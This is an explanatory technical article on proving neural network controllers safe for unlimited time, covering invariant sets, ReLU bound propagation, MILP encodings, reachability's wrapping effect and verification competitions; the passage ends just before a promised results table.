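# Set-based and abstraction-based verification of neural network controllers for unbounded-time safety

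## What does it take to prove a neural controller safe for unlimited time?

A neural network controller takes in the state of a machine, such as the speed of a car or the angle of a balancing pole, and outputs the next control action. Engineers often train one by reinforcement learning: the network starts by acting more or less at random, receives numerical rewards for good outcomes, and adjusts its weights to collect more of them. The trained network has thousands of weights, and nobody can check it by reading them. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. For a controller, the basic property is safety, which means that the machine never enters a dangerous state. A car or a balancing robot has no fixed stopping time, so a full proof has to hold however long the machine runs. Many verification methods for neural controllers cover only a fixed number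 of steps.

### The closed loop and its reach set

The machine under control is the plant. Its state x is a list of n real numbers. At each time step the controller π turns the state into an action, and the plant's update function f turns the state and the action into the next state x':

x' = f(x, π(x)) + c, where the disturbance c may be any element of a fixed set C.

The plant and controller form a closed loop, in which each one's output is the other's input at every step. A safety question also specifies an initial set X₀ of states where the loop may start and a failure set B of states it must never enter. The reach set contains every state the loop can reach from X₀ in any number of steps. The loop is safe exactly when the reach set and B share no states.

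*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) uses adaptive cruise control as its running example. A lead car drives at a constant 28 m/s, and at each step the controller of the car behind it either accelerates or decelerates by 1 m/s². The failure set contains every state in which the gap between the cars is zero or less. A controller that always brakes is trivially safe but useless, so training has to reward the car for approaching the lead car, which creates a risk of collision.

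Proving a neural controller safe for unlimited time requires analyzing the network together with the system it controls. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system with a neural component, points out that open-loop tools, which analyze only the network, cannot establish that a closed loop stays safe over time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can behave robustly at every step and still fail, because small errors compound over a long run.

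A proof about the closed loop applies only to the model, so it may not hold for the real car if f describes the car inaccurately. Most of the models here also run in discrete time, so they leave out what happens between steps.

### Why testing leaves the question open

A toy loop, simple enough to solve by hand, shows the difficulty. Let x be a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, positive to the right and negative to the left. The controller steers back by half the distance, π(x) = −x/2, and wind then pushes the vehicle by up to 1 m either way:

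x' = x − x/2 + c, with c between −1 and 1.

The vehicle starts within 1 m of the centre. In the worst case, its distance grows to 1.5 m after one step, then 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375, approaching 2 m but never reaching it. The reach set is therefore every position less than 2 m from the centre. If there is a wall 1.9 m from the centre on each side, the vehicle can't hit it within three steps but can on the fourth. A simulation would find the crash only if the wind happened to blow at nearly full strength in one direction for several steps in a row.

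Testing cannot prove a neural controller safe for unlimited time, because a finite number of runs leaves nearly all of the infinitely many initial states untried, and because each run ends. Bacci and colleagues capped their cruise-control training episodes at 1,000 steps of 0.1 seconds, so a perfect score in training covers only 100 seconds of driving.

Exact computation is sometimes possible for one fixed initial state and a fixed number of steps. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that when each state has finitely many successors, a finite model captures everything that can follow from that initial state within those steps. The model is no longer finite when it must cover a whole region of initial states. For unlimited time, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved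 that no algorithm can decide, for every closed loop with a neural controller, whether it ever reaches a given target set. This holds even when the plant only copies the network's output into the next state, the network has three inputs and six hidden layers, and there is only one initial state. The proof builds a network that carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a minimal computer with two counters and a program, each time it runs. Feeding the output back in runs the whole program, so an algorithm that could always decide reachability would also solve the halting problem for these machines, which is known to be impossible.

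Every correct verification method must therefore leave some loops undecided. A method's practical value depends on how many loops it can decide among those engineers care about.

### Overapproximation, soundness and the meaning of a failed proof

The reach set of a realistic loop seldom has a usable formula, so verifiers compute an overapproximation, which is a set that contains every reachable state and may contain others. If the overapproximation does not overlap the failure set, neither does the reach set. Such a method is sound, meaning that whenever it returns "safe", the model is safe.

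If an overapproximation touches the failure set B, the verdict is "inconclusive", because it may touch B only at states the loop can never reach. Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compares this to approximating dogs as animals with four legs. This description rules out animals without four legs, but a four-legged animal could be a dog or a horse. Proving the controller unsafe requires an actual trajectory from X₀ into B.

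Boxes, which give one interval for each state variable, are the simplest sets to compute with. Interval arithmetic pushes a box through a formula by calculating with the endpoints. For example, [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d], and multiplying by a negative number swaps the endpoints. The method is fast and sound, but its bounds can be very loose. In the toy loop with x in [−2, 2], the steering term −x/2 lies in [−1, 1], so adding it to x gives [−3, 3], and the wind widens this to [−4, 4]. The true range of the next state is [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic doubles it by treating position and steering as independent, although the steering always opposes the position. Starting from the initial interval [−1, 1], the same calculation gives [−2.5, 2.5] and then [−4.75, 4.75]. With walls at 3 m, it cannot rule out contact at the second step, even though the vehicle never gets 2 m from the centre.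 Rewriting the formula as x/2 + c before calculating removes the error.

Rewriting is harder when the controller is a neural network. Most of the methods here assume a ReLU network, in which each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise (ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)). The toy controller is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons, since −x/2 = −½·ReLU(x) + ½·ReLU(−x). Only the first neuron is active when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative. The network is linear for any fixed on/off pattern of its neurons, so it is piecewise linear overall. A network with 128 hidden neurons has up to 2¹²⁸ patterns, too many to check one at a time.

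### The invariance principle

Overapproximation deals with the infinity of initial states. A different idea deals with the infinity of time steps, and every unbounded-time proof described here rests on it. Write F(S) for the set of all states the loop can reach in one step from a state in S, under any disturbance in C. Suppose a set I has these properties:

- it contains the initial set: X₀ ⊆ I;
- it is closed under one step: F(I) ⊆ I;
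- it misses the failure set: I ∩ B = ∅.

Then the closed loop is safe for unlimited time.

*Proof.* The initial state x₀ lies in I, because I contains X₀. If the state x_t lies in I, then x_{t+1} lies in F(I), and so in I, because I is closed under one step. By induction every state of every trajectory lies in I. Since I misses B, no trajectory ever enters B. ∎

A set is invariant if one step of the loop maps every state in it back into the set. A loop that starts inside such a set never leaves it, so checking a single step replaces checking infinitely many. In the toy loop with walls at 3 m, the interval [−2, 2] contains the starting positions and excludes the walls, and one step maps it into itself. This proves, without simulation, that the loop never reaches the walls.

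If a loop is safe, its reach set satisfies all three conditions, so a suitable I always exists. The difficulty is finding one that a computer can store and check. Bacci and colleagues build theirs from the initial set. They compute overapproximations X₁, X₂, X₃, ..., one per time step, until some X_k lies inside the union of the earlier ones. That union is then closed, because a step from any of its sets leads either to the next set or to X_k, which the union already contains.

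Another approach is to guess an invariant set and then check it. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, consider an authority that must certify a vendor's controller and cannot retrain it. They propose a candidate box and use α,β-CROWN, a program that bounds the outputs of neural networks, to check whether one step maps the box into itself. The program returns "true", "false" or "unknown". A "false" result rules out the candidate but does not show that the controller is unsafe. In the toy loop, for example, the interval [−1, 1] is not invariant, since the vehicle can move from 1 m to 1.5 m, but the loop is safe. Control engineers also describe candidates by a barrier function h, with I = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to use the same program to check whether such a set is invariant.

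### Small enough to be safe, coarse enough to be closed

A smaller I is more likely to miss the failure set, but I often has to be large to be closed, because it must contain everything that one step from it can produce. In the toy loop, the interval [−a, a] maps to [−(a/2 + 1), a/2 + 1], so it is closed only if a is at least 2. With walls at 3 m, it is safe only if a is less than 3, so any a from 2 up to but not including 3 gives a proof. If the walls are at exactly 2 m, the loop is still safe because the vehicle never quite reaches them, but no interval that includes its endpoints works, so a verifier restricted to such intervals would search forever.

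The set of all states outside B, the obvious candidate, usually fails too. A car 1 m behind its leader and 10 m/s faster has not crashed yet, but it will if its brakes can slow it by only 1 m/s each second. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) points out more generally that, for some target sets, no controller can make the set invariant.

The shape used to overapproximate the reach set can determine whether a safety proof succeeds. Bacci and colleagues trained a cruise controller to keep a distance of 10 m, started the cars 20 to 40 m apart, and tried three kinds of shape. Boxes bound the position of each car separately and don't bound the gap directly, so the computed set soon included a gap of zero. Octagons, which also bound sums and differences of pairs of variables, kept the gap positive. But they bounded the absolute positions too,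 and since both cars drive on for ever, every step produced a new set further down the road that the earlier sets didn't cover. A template polyhedron, a shape whose faces may be perpendicular only to directions fixed in advance, worked because the chosen directions bounded the gap but not the absolute positions. The resulting set was unbounded along the road and tight around the gap, and it was both invariant and safe. The researchers chose the directions by hand, so the proof relied on human knowledge of which quantities matter.

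### When the loop is random

The conditions above must hold for every possible disturbance. If an actuator sometimes ignores its command, a sequence of ignored commands that ends in failure may always be possible. A yes-or-no analysis can then never return "safe", so it is more useful to ask how probable failure is.

A Markov process is a model in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Suppose a car approaching a wall will crash unless at least one of its next two brake commands works, and each command fails independently with probability 0.1. The probability of a crash is 0 within one step and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 within two. In general, let p_k(s) be the probability of reaching the failure set within k steps from state s. If s is in the failure set, p_k(s) = 1. Otherwise, p₀(s) = 0, and for k ≥ 1, p_k(s) is the average of p_{k−1} over the possible next states,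 weighted by their probabilities.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds a choice before each random outcome. Verifiers use this choice to account for the detail they lose when they group states. Suppose a verifier groups a region of states into one abstract state, and the controller brakes in one part of the region and coasts in the other. The MDP includes both parts as choices. If braking leads to a crash with probability 0.01 and coasting with probability 0.1, the larger figure is a valid upper bound on the crash probability for every state in the region. Bacci and Parker prove that the bound holds in general, and their method MOSAIC ("MOdel SAfe Intelligent Control") uses it for controllers with faulty actuators. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) covers controllers that pick their actions at random. It uses an interval MDP, or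 IMDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.5, instead of a single number.

MOSAIC and the 2022 IMDP method are both finite-horizon: they bound the probability of failure within a chosen number of steps k and guarantee nothing beyond step k. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) also describes MOSAIC as finite-horizon, and describes the 2021 template-polyhedra method as the first to verify a neural policy for unbounded time. The horizon matters because a loop that fails with probability 0.001 at each step fails within 10 steps about 1% of the time, within 1,000 steps about 63% of the time, and eventually with probability 1.

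Work on non-probabilistic control loops also still often covers only bounded time. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines safety over a fixed number of steps T for its new verifier. Marzari and colleagues still list infinite-horizon behaviour among the field's open problems.

| Family | Example | Time covered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reachability | Akinwande and colleagues | Bounded | "Safe" or inconclusive |
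| Template polyhedra | Bacci and colleagues | Unbounded | "Safe" or inconclusive |
| Invariant-set candidates and barrier functions | Song and colleagues | Unbounded | "Safe" or inconclusive |
| MDP abstraction (MOSAIC) | Bacci and Parker, 2020 | Bounded | Upper bound on the probability of failure |
| IMDP abstraction | Bacci and Parker, 2022 | Bounded | Upper bound on the probability of failure |

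## How does a verifier reason about a ReLU network?

A proof about the closed loop needs a bound on what the controller can output over a whole region of states. Verifiers get this bound in three main ways, which differ in cost and tightness: interval propagation, linear relaxation and mixed-integer linear programming. A network small enough to check by hand shows how they compare:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x), for x between −2 and 2.

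The example network has one input x, two hidden neurons p = ReLU(x + 1) and q = ReLU(x), and the output p − 2q. The output is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and falls to −1 at x = 2, so its maximum is 1. If safety requires that the output never exceed 1.2, the network meets the requirement, and a verifier has to prove this without using the graph.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation passes a box through the network one layer at a time. If x lies in [−2, 2], then x + 1 lies in [−1, 3]. ReLU is nondecreasing, so applying it to the endpoints gives the bounds [0, 3] for p and [0, 2] for q. The output p − 2q then lies in [0 − 4, 3 − 0] = [−4, 3].

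The upper bound of 3 is sound but too loose to prove the requirement. It combines p = 3, which needs x = 2, with q = 0, which needs x ≤ 0. The same loss of dependence doubled the range in the lane-keeping example, and in a deep network it recurs at every layer. In return, calculating the bound takes little more computation than running the network.

Intervals also show which neurons are linear over the region. A neuron takes an input z (its weighted sum plus bias) and outputs y = ReLU(z), and the intervals give lower and upper bounds l and u on z over the region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on everywhere in the region and y = z. If u ≤ 0, it is off everywhere and y = 0. Both cases are linear and easy to handle. Only a neuron with l < 0 < u is undecided, and the methods below differ in how they treat such neurons. In the example, p and q are both undecided.

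### Linear relaxation: the triangle and CROWN

The graph of an undecided ReLU between l and u is a bent line. The smallest convex set around it is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which three linear inequalities describe:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Bacci describes an early verifier, Planet, that used these inequalities for every neuron whose on/off status it could not determine. Replacing each of these neurons with its triangle turns the network into a linear program (a linear objective under linear constraints), which computers can solve efficiently. The result is an overapproximation because the triangle contains the neuron's true graph.

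For p, the bounds are l = −1 and u = 3, so p ≤ 3(x + 2)/4. For q, the useful inequalities are q ≥ 0 and q ≥ x. Together they give

f(x) ≤ 3(x + 2)/4 − 2·max(0, x),

which peaks at x = 0 with the value 1.5. The bound is half the interval bound because both neurons now depend on the same x. It is still above 1.2, because the triangle allows p to be 1.5 at x = 0, where its true value is 1.

Solving a linear program for every bound is slow on a large network. The CROWN family of methods, which includes α,β-CROWN, keeps the triangle's upper edge but replaces its two lower edges with a single line, y ≥ αz, where α may be any number from 0 to 1. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* sets out the procedure. It starts from the formula for the output and works backwards. To get an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each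 neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower line, then moves to the layer before. At the input layer, what remains is one linear function of the inputs, and its maximum over a box is easy to read off. In the example:

f(x) ≤ 3(x + 2)/4 − 2αx = 1.5 + (0.75 − 2α)x.

On [−2, 2] the right-hand side is at most 1.5 + 2·|0.75 − 2α|. This bound is 3 when α = 0, no better than with intervals, and 4 when α = 1. Fast-Lin, an older method that Bacci also reviews, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). For q that slope is 1/2, so the bound is 2. The bound is smallest at α = 3/8, where it equals the triangle's bound of 1.5.

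α,β-CROWN optimises the slopes by gradient ascent, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verification tools. A backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor (GPU) can run many at once. But the procedure needs the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. Running the same backward pass from each of those neurons in turn gives the tightest bounds.

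### Exact answers from the big-M encoding

Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, optimises a linear objective under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. A variable d that can only be 0 or 1 is enough to describe a ReLU exactly. In the encoding that Bacci uses, d = 0 means that the neuron is on and d = 1 that it is off. M is a large constant:

0 ≤ y − z ≤ M·d
0 ≤ y ≤ M·(1 − d)

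*If d = 0*, the first line becomes 0 ≤ y − z ≤ 0, so y = z and the neuron outputs its input unchanged. The second line becomes 0 ≤ y ≤ M, so z must lie between 0 and M.

*If d = 1*, the second line becomes 0 ≤ y ≤ 0, so the neuron's output y is 0. The first line becomes 0 ≤ −z ≤ M, so z lies between −M and 0.

At z = 0 both values of d are allowed, and both give y = 0. The constraints therefore hold exactly when y = ReLU(z), provided z lies between −M and M. The weighted sums between layers are linear, so the program includes them as equations.

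For the example, the two binary variables allow four combinations:

| p | q | Values of x | Output | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −2 to −1 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | −1 to 0 | x + 1 | 1 |
| on | on | 0 to 2 | 1 − x | 1 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

The optimum is 1, the true maximum, which proves the requirement.

### Why M must bound every neuron

If M is too small, the encoding excludes valid inputs. In the example, the input to p reaches 3 at x = 2, but setting M = 2 limits it to 2, so no solution has x greater than 1. The solver would then return 0 as the minimum of f on [−2, 2], although f(2) = −1. A verifier using this encoding could therefore "prove" the false claim that the output is never negative. To guarantee soundness, M must be at least |z| for every neuron and every input in the region.

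Bacci says M can come from reachable bounds or from experiment. A value found by experiment provides no guarantee until someone confirms it with a bound on every neuron. One pass of interval propagation computes these bounds, which give M = 3 in the example.

No finite M works if a neuron's input can grow without limit, so the region must bound every quantity that the network takes as input, but it need not bound the rest of the state. For example, Bacci's cruise controller takes only its own speed and the gap to the lead car as inputs. A set of states that bounds these two quantities can still have a valid M even if the cars' positions along the road are unbounded.

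### Encoding a discrete action

Many controllers choose from a short list of actions instead of outputting a number. The network has one output neuron per action, and the controller takes the action with the largest output. This rule is called argmax. To state that the controller chooses action a, Bacci adds one inequality for every action j:

o_j − o_a ≤ 0,

where o_j is the output for action j. These inequalities are linear and need no extra binary variables. If two outputs tie for the largest, both actions satisfy their inequalities, so the verifier considers both. That may add a behaviour the real controller never shows, but it cannot hide one.

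Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with the actions forward, left and right. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the robot must not choose forward, even if sensor noise slightly shifts its readings. The verifier takes a small box of readings around the nominal one and searches it for a point where the network's outputs satisfy o_forward ≥ o_left and o_forward ≥ o_right. Any such point is a counterexample, except possibly when forward ties with another action. If the constraints have no solution in the box, the controller never chooses forward there. Bacci and colleagues use the same constraints, one action at a time, to compute the states that can follow a given set of states.

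### Branch and bound: from cheap bounds to exact answers

When a bound is inconclusive, a verifier can split the region and bound each part separately, a strategy called branch and bound. On a smaller region, more neurons are always active or always inactive, and the triangle relaxations of the rest are tighter. Repeated splitting therefore brings the bounds from the faster methods closer to the exact result.

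In the example, suppose the verifier splits [−2, 2] at x = 0. On the left half, q is off and the input to p lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle gives p ≤ (x + 2)/2, which is at most 1. On the right half, both neurons are on and f(x) = 1 − x, which is also at most 1. One split therefore lowers the bound from 1.5 to the exact maximum, 1. Interval propagation benefits less because on the right half it still pairs p = 3 with q = 0. It needs at least four pieces there to lower the bound to 1.2. A tighter method takes more computation per piece but can need far fewer pieces.

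A verifier can also split on a neuron, adding the constraint z ≥ 0 in one branch and z ≤ 0 in the other. After splitting all k undecided neurons, the network is linear on each remaining piece and the answer is exact, but there may be up to 2^k pieces. Most runs avoid this worst case because the verifier discards a piece as soon as its bound is tight enough to prove the property there.

α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries to bound the whole region without splitting, and only then begins to split. When it splits the input box, the obvious choice is the longest side. *Bridging Control* usually prefers to multiply each side's length by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, and to cut where the product is largest. A GPU can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at the same time. If the time limit runs out while some boxes remain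 open, the result is inconclusive.

MILP solvers also use branch and bound, so a needlessly large M slows them down. A solver typically starts by letting each d take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. For a neuron with input z, the big-M constraints then allow y to be as large as (z + M)/2. In the example, this gives an initial upper bound on f of (M + 1)/2, which is 2 with M = 3 and 50.5 with M = 100. The solver eventually returns 1 in both cases, but with a looser bound it can discard fewer branches early. Giving each neuron its own limits, with −l replacing M on the first line and u replacing it on the second, produces the triangle exactly and an initial bound of 1.5.

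A MILP method by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, which Bacci reviews, first calculates the bounds l and u on each neuron's input, then drops the binary variable of every neuron that the bounds show is always active or always inactive. It ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier exact verifier. Tighter bounds take longer to compute, so they are worthwhile only if they shorten the search by more than the extra time spent on them.

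The number of inputs matters most to a verifier that splits the input box. Cutting every side into ten gives 10,000 boxes for a controller with four inputs. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, the same cut gives 10³⁰⁷² boxes. Input splitting therefore suits controllers that read a few physical quantities better than those that read camera images. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

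### Why no method is fast on every network

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, a result that Marzari and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues (2017). A fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm, despite decades of trying. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Ladner and colleagues describe a set of competition problems that encodes 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

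Each variable is a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause "A or B or not C" is false only when A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1. For inputs of 0 and 1, the neuron ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The network has one such neuron per clause, and its output o₁ is 1 minus their sum, so o₁ ≥ 1 exactly when every clause is true.

Fractional inputs must be ruled out, since A = B = C = ½ also gives zero. Two more neurons per variable do this by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The sum of these terms over all variables is o₂. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when some input gives o₁ ≥ 1 and o₂ ≤ 0. With v variables and c clauses, the network has only c + 2v hidden neurons, so a fast exact verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

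The result concerns the worst case, and a trained controller need not resemble a hard logic puzzle. But it does mean that every exact verifier probably takes exponentially long on some networks, and that better engineering will let verifiers handle more networks without eliminating the exponential worst case.

### What present solvers can handle

The contest, VNN-COMP, gives tools the same problems on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams worked on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks that year. The 2026 edition ranked 13 tools on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, totaling 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck's developers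 at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

Marabou, a well-known exact verifier, does not appear in the 2026 ranking. It extends Reluplex, which guesses whether each neuron is on or off, backtracks when the guesses contradict each other, and splits a neuron into both cases if it has to keep revising the guess. Marzari and colleagues list Marabou as sound and complete, meaning it always reaches a correct verdict given enough time.

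The benchmarks range from tiny control networks to large image classifiers:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
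| VGG16 | Image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems vary only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. ACAS Xu has only 300 neurons, but its original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem.

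Even α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, leaves some problems unsolved. Ladner and colleagues report a test of it on six image classifiers that had been trained to be easier to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, it timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, or about 5%. It timed out most often, on 14.33% of problems, for a wide seven-layer network whose input pixels could each change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For the same architecture trained and tested for changes of up to 8/255, it timed out on only 1.32%. Evidently, both a network's training and its size affect how long verification takes.

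The ranking doesn't show which tool is best for a small ReLU controller. Each benchmark counts equally, so a tool that supports many kinds of network has an advantage over one that handles a single kind well. Not every "verified" answer in the contest is a proof. SobolBox, which placed twelfth, searches for the extremes of the output by sampling and optimisation, and its developer calls its "verified" answers unsound. NNV, which placed fifth, includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

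Many verification algorithms model the network in exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network runs in finite precision, so rounding can make its output differ slightly from the one the proof covers. Earlier editions of the contest accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so two tools with opposite answers could in principle both count as correct. The 2026 rules require each counterexample to be checked against the original constraints. A counterexample whose output meets them only to within 0.0001 still earns the tool its points, but it cannot prove another tool wrong. PyRAT's developers say that its calculations on ordinary processors account for rounding.

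### From one evaluation to a closed loop

All these tools check whether a single evaluation of a network gives an output that satisfies a given condition, for every input in a given region. The result does not cover the system that the network controls, as *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) also points out. A proof about ACAS Xu, for example, shows that the network gives certain advice in certain situations, but not that two aircraft following the advice stay apart.

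For example, in the lane-keeping loop, a verifier can prove that the controller π(x) = −x/2 always steers towards the centre and never by more than 1 m when the vehicle is within 2 m of it. The wind can still push the vehicle into a wall 1.9 m from the centre.

The verifier has to include the plant to prove anything about the vehicle. α,β-CROWN accepts any formula built from the operations it supports, so a user can give it the whole update f(x, π(x)) instead of the controller alone. A MILP can include a linear plant as extra equations. The resulting bound covers the closed loop for only one time step.

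## Why does step-by-step reachability usually stop at a finite horizon?

A verifier that can bound one step of the closed loop can bound many by repeating the calculation. In forward reachability analysis, it computes a set that contains every state the loop can be in after one step, then starts the next step from that set. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes the simplest version, in which the verifier puts a box around the possible next states at each step.

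The procedure can run for any number of steps, but the computed sets often grow even when the true sets do not. Eventually they touch the failure set and the proof fails.

### One step of the calculation

Each step starts from a set X̂ₜ that contains every state the loop can be in at step t. The verifier then does the following:

1. It bounds the controller's output over X̂ₜ, using the methods of the previous section.
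2. It pushes the states and actions through the plant's update function f and adds the disturbances in C.
3. It encloses the result in a shape that a computer can store. This shape is X̂ₜ₊₁.
4. It checks whether X̂ₜ₊₁ overlaps the failure set.

The method is sound because an overapproximation of the states at step t leads to an overapproximation at step t + 1. But the verifier cannot distinguish reachable states from spurious ones, so if X̂ₜ includes a state that the loop can never reach, X̂ₜ₊₁ includes that state's successors too.

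Many plants move continuously, following a differential equation, while a typical controller reads the state every 0.1 seconds and holds its action until the next reading. The verifier therefore also has to enclose all the motion between readings.

### Error accumulation: the rotating square

Suppose one step of a closed loop rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin, and the initial set is the square with corners (±1, ±1). The true set never grows. After one step the square stands on a corner, and after two steps it matches the initial set again.

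A verifier that stores only boxes has to draw an upright square around the tilted one. The tilted square's corners lie √2 from the centre, so the new square's sides are √2 times as long. The next step rotates this larger square, including corners that the loop can never reach, and the sides grow by √2 again. After ten steps they are (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times their original length. If the failure set begins 10 units from the origin, the boxes touch it at step seven, although the loop's actual state never gets more than √2 from the origin.

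This growth is known as the wrapping effect, and it can make a proof fail even when the loop is stable. If each step also shrinks the state by 10%, the true set is about a third of its original width after ten steps. The box's sides still grow by a factor of 0.9 × √2 ≈ 1.27 a step, so after ten steps they are 11 times as long. With a 45-degree rotation at each step, the boxes shrink only if each step contracts the state by more than 29%.

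### What each set representation keeps and loses

A more flexible shape can avoid this error. A zonotope is a centre point c plus a sum of arrows g₁, g₂, ..., each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1:

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + ..., with every βᵢ between −1 and 1.

The square is a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1). To rotate it, the verifier rotates the two arrows, which adds no error. Any other linear map can also be applied exactly.

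ReLU neurons are harder because their graph bends at zero, and a zonotope cannot represent that bend exactly. The verifier encloses the graph in a straight band and adds a new arrow to account for the band's width. If 100 neurons could be either on or off at every step, 50 steps add 5,000 arrows. Tools limit the number by replacing many small arrows with a box, which brings back some of the wrapping error.

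Star sets, polynomial zonotopes and hybrid zonotopes extend this idea. A star set also adds up arrows, but any list of linear inequalities can constrain its coefficients, so it can represent any bounded polyhedron. It can handle a ReLU exactly by splitting into two stars, one for each side of the bend, though the number of stars may double with every undecided neuron. A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of the coefficients, so it can represent curved sets such as the points (β, β²), which form an arc of a parabola that no convex set can approximate closely. A hybrid zonotope restricts some coefficients to −1 or 1 and links coefficients through linear equations, so it can describe many separate flat-sided pieces at once.

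A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that covers the remaining error, for example x₀ − x₀³/6 + [−0.001, 0.001]. The polynomial preserves the dependence on the initial state, but the remainder is a box, so wrapping can enlarge it.

| Representation | What it keeps | What it loses or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Box | The range of each variable | All relations between variables |
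| Zonotope | Linear relations | Curves and asymmetry |
| Star set | Any linear constraints | Curves; exact ReLUs multiply the sets |
| Taylor model | A polynomial link to the initial state | Whatever goes into the remainder |
| Polynomial zonotope | Curved and non-convex shapes | Overlap and containment are harder to check |
| Hybrid zonotope | Every linear piece of a ReLU network | The description grows with each step |

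### The lost link between state and control

Even with a good shape for the set of states, a verifier loses precision if it treats the action as independent of the state, as interval arithmetic does in the lane-keeping loop. The loss compounds. Without wind, steering by −x/2 halves the true distance from the centre at every step, but the computed interval grows by half. After ten steps, the interval is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times too wide.

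Linear bounds on the network preserve the link between the steering and x. If they keep the steering within e of −x/2, each step changes the interval's half-width from w to w/2 + e. Over repeated steps, the half-width approaches 2e because the loop halves the existing error each time it adds e.

In practice e depends on w, since linear bounds get looser over a wider region. For a smooth curve the error grows roughly with the square of the width. Taking e = w² gives this rule for the next half-width:

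w' = w/2 + w².

An initial half-width of 0.4 falls to 0.36, then 0.31, and keeps shrinking, but one of 0.6 grows to 0.66, 0.77, 0.97, 1.42 and 2.74. A slightly larger initial set can therefore make a tight calculation useless, which is why verifiers often split the initial set into pieces and analyse each separately.

Akinwande and colleagues distinguish two ways to handle the links between steps. Concrete reachability replaces the set with a fresh box at every step and discards all relations. Symbolic reachability expresses each later state through linear bounds on the initial state and all the disturbances so far. This gives tighter bounds, but a bound on step 50 passes through 50 copies of the network and plant. Long horizons therefore take a lot of computation, and the horizon has to be fixed before the formula is built.

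### What the competition tools can prove

Developers of closed-loop verifiers compare their tools each year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition attached to a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round for neural controllers, with four tools and 12 benchmarks. The plants have between 2 state variables (a single pendulum) and 12 (an airplane and a quadrotor), and the networks have at most a thousand neurons.

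Every benchmark has a finite horizon, from 0.4 to 40 seconds. This is 10 to 50 control steps for all benchmarks except CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, which has 500. Some benchmarks also require the closed-loop system to reach a goal region.

A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 but not in 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives its results on the same 12 benchmarks. Several benchmarks have more than one controller or starting condition, so the table counts instances. "Falsified" means the tool found a violation.

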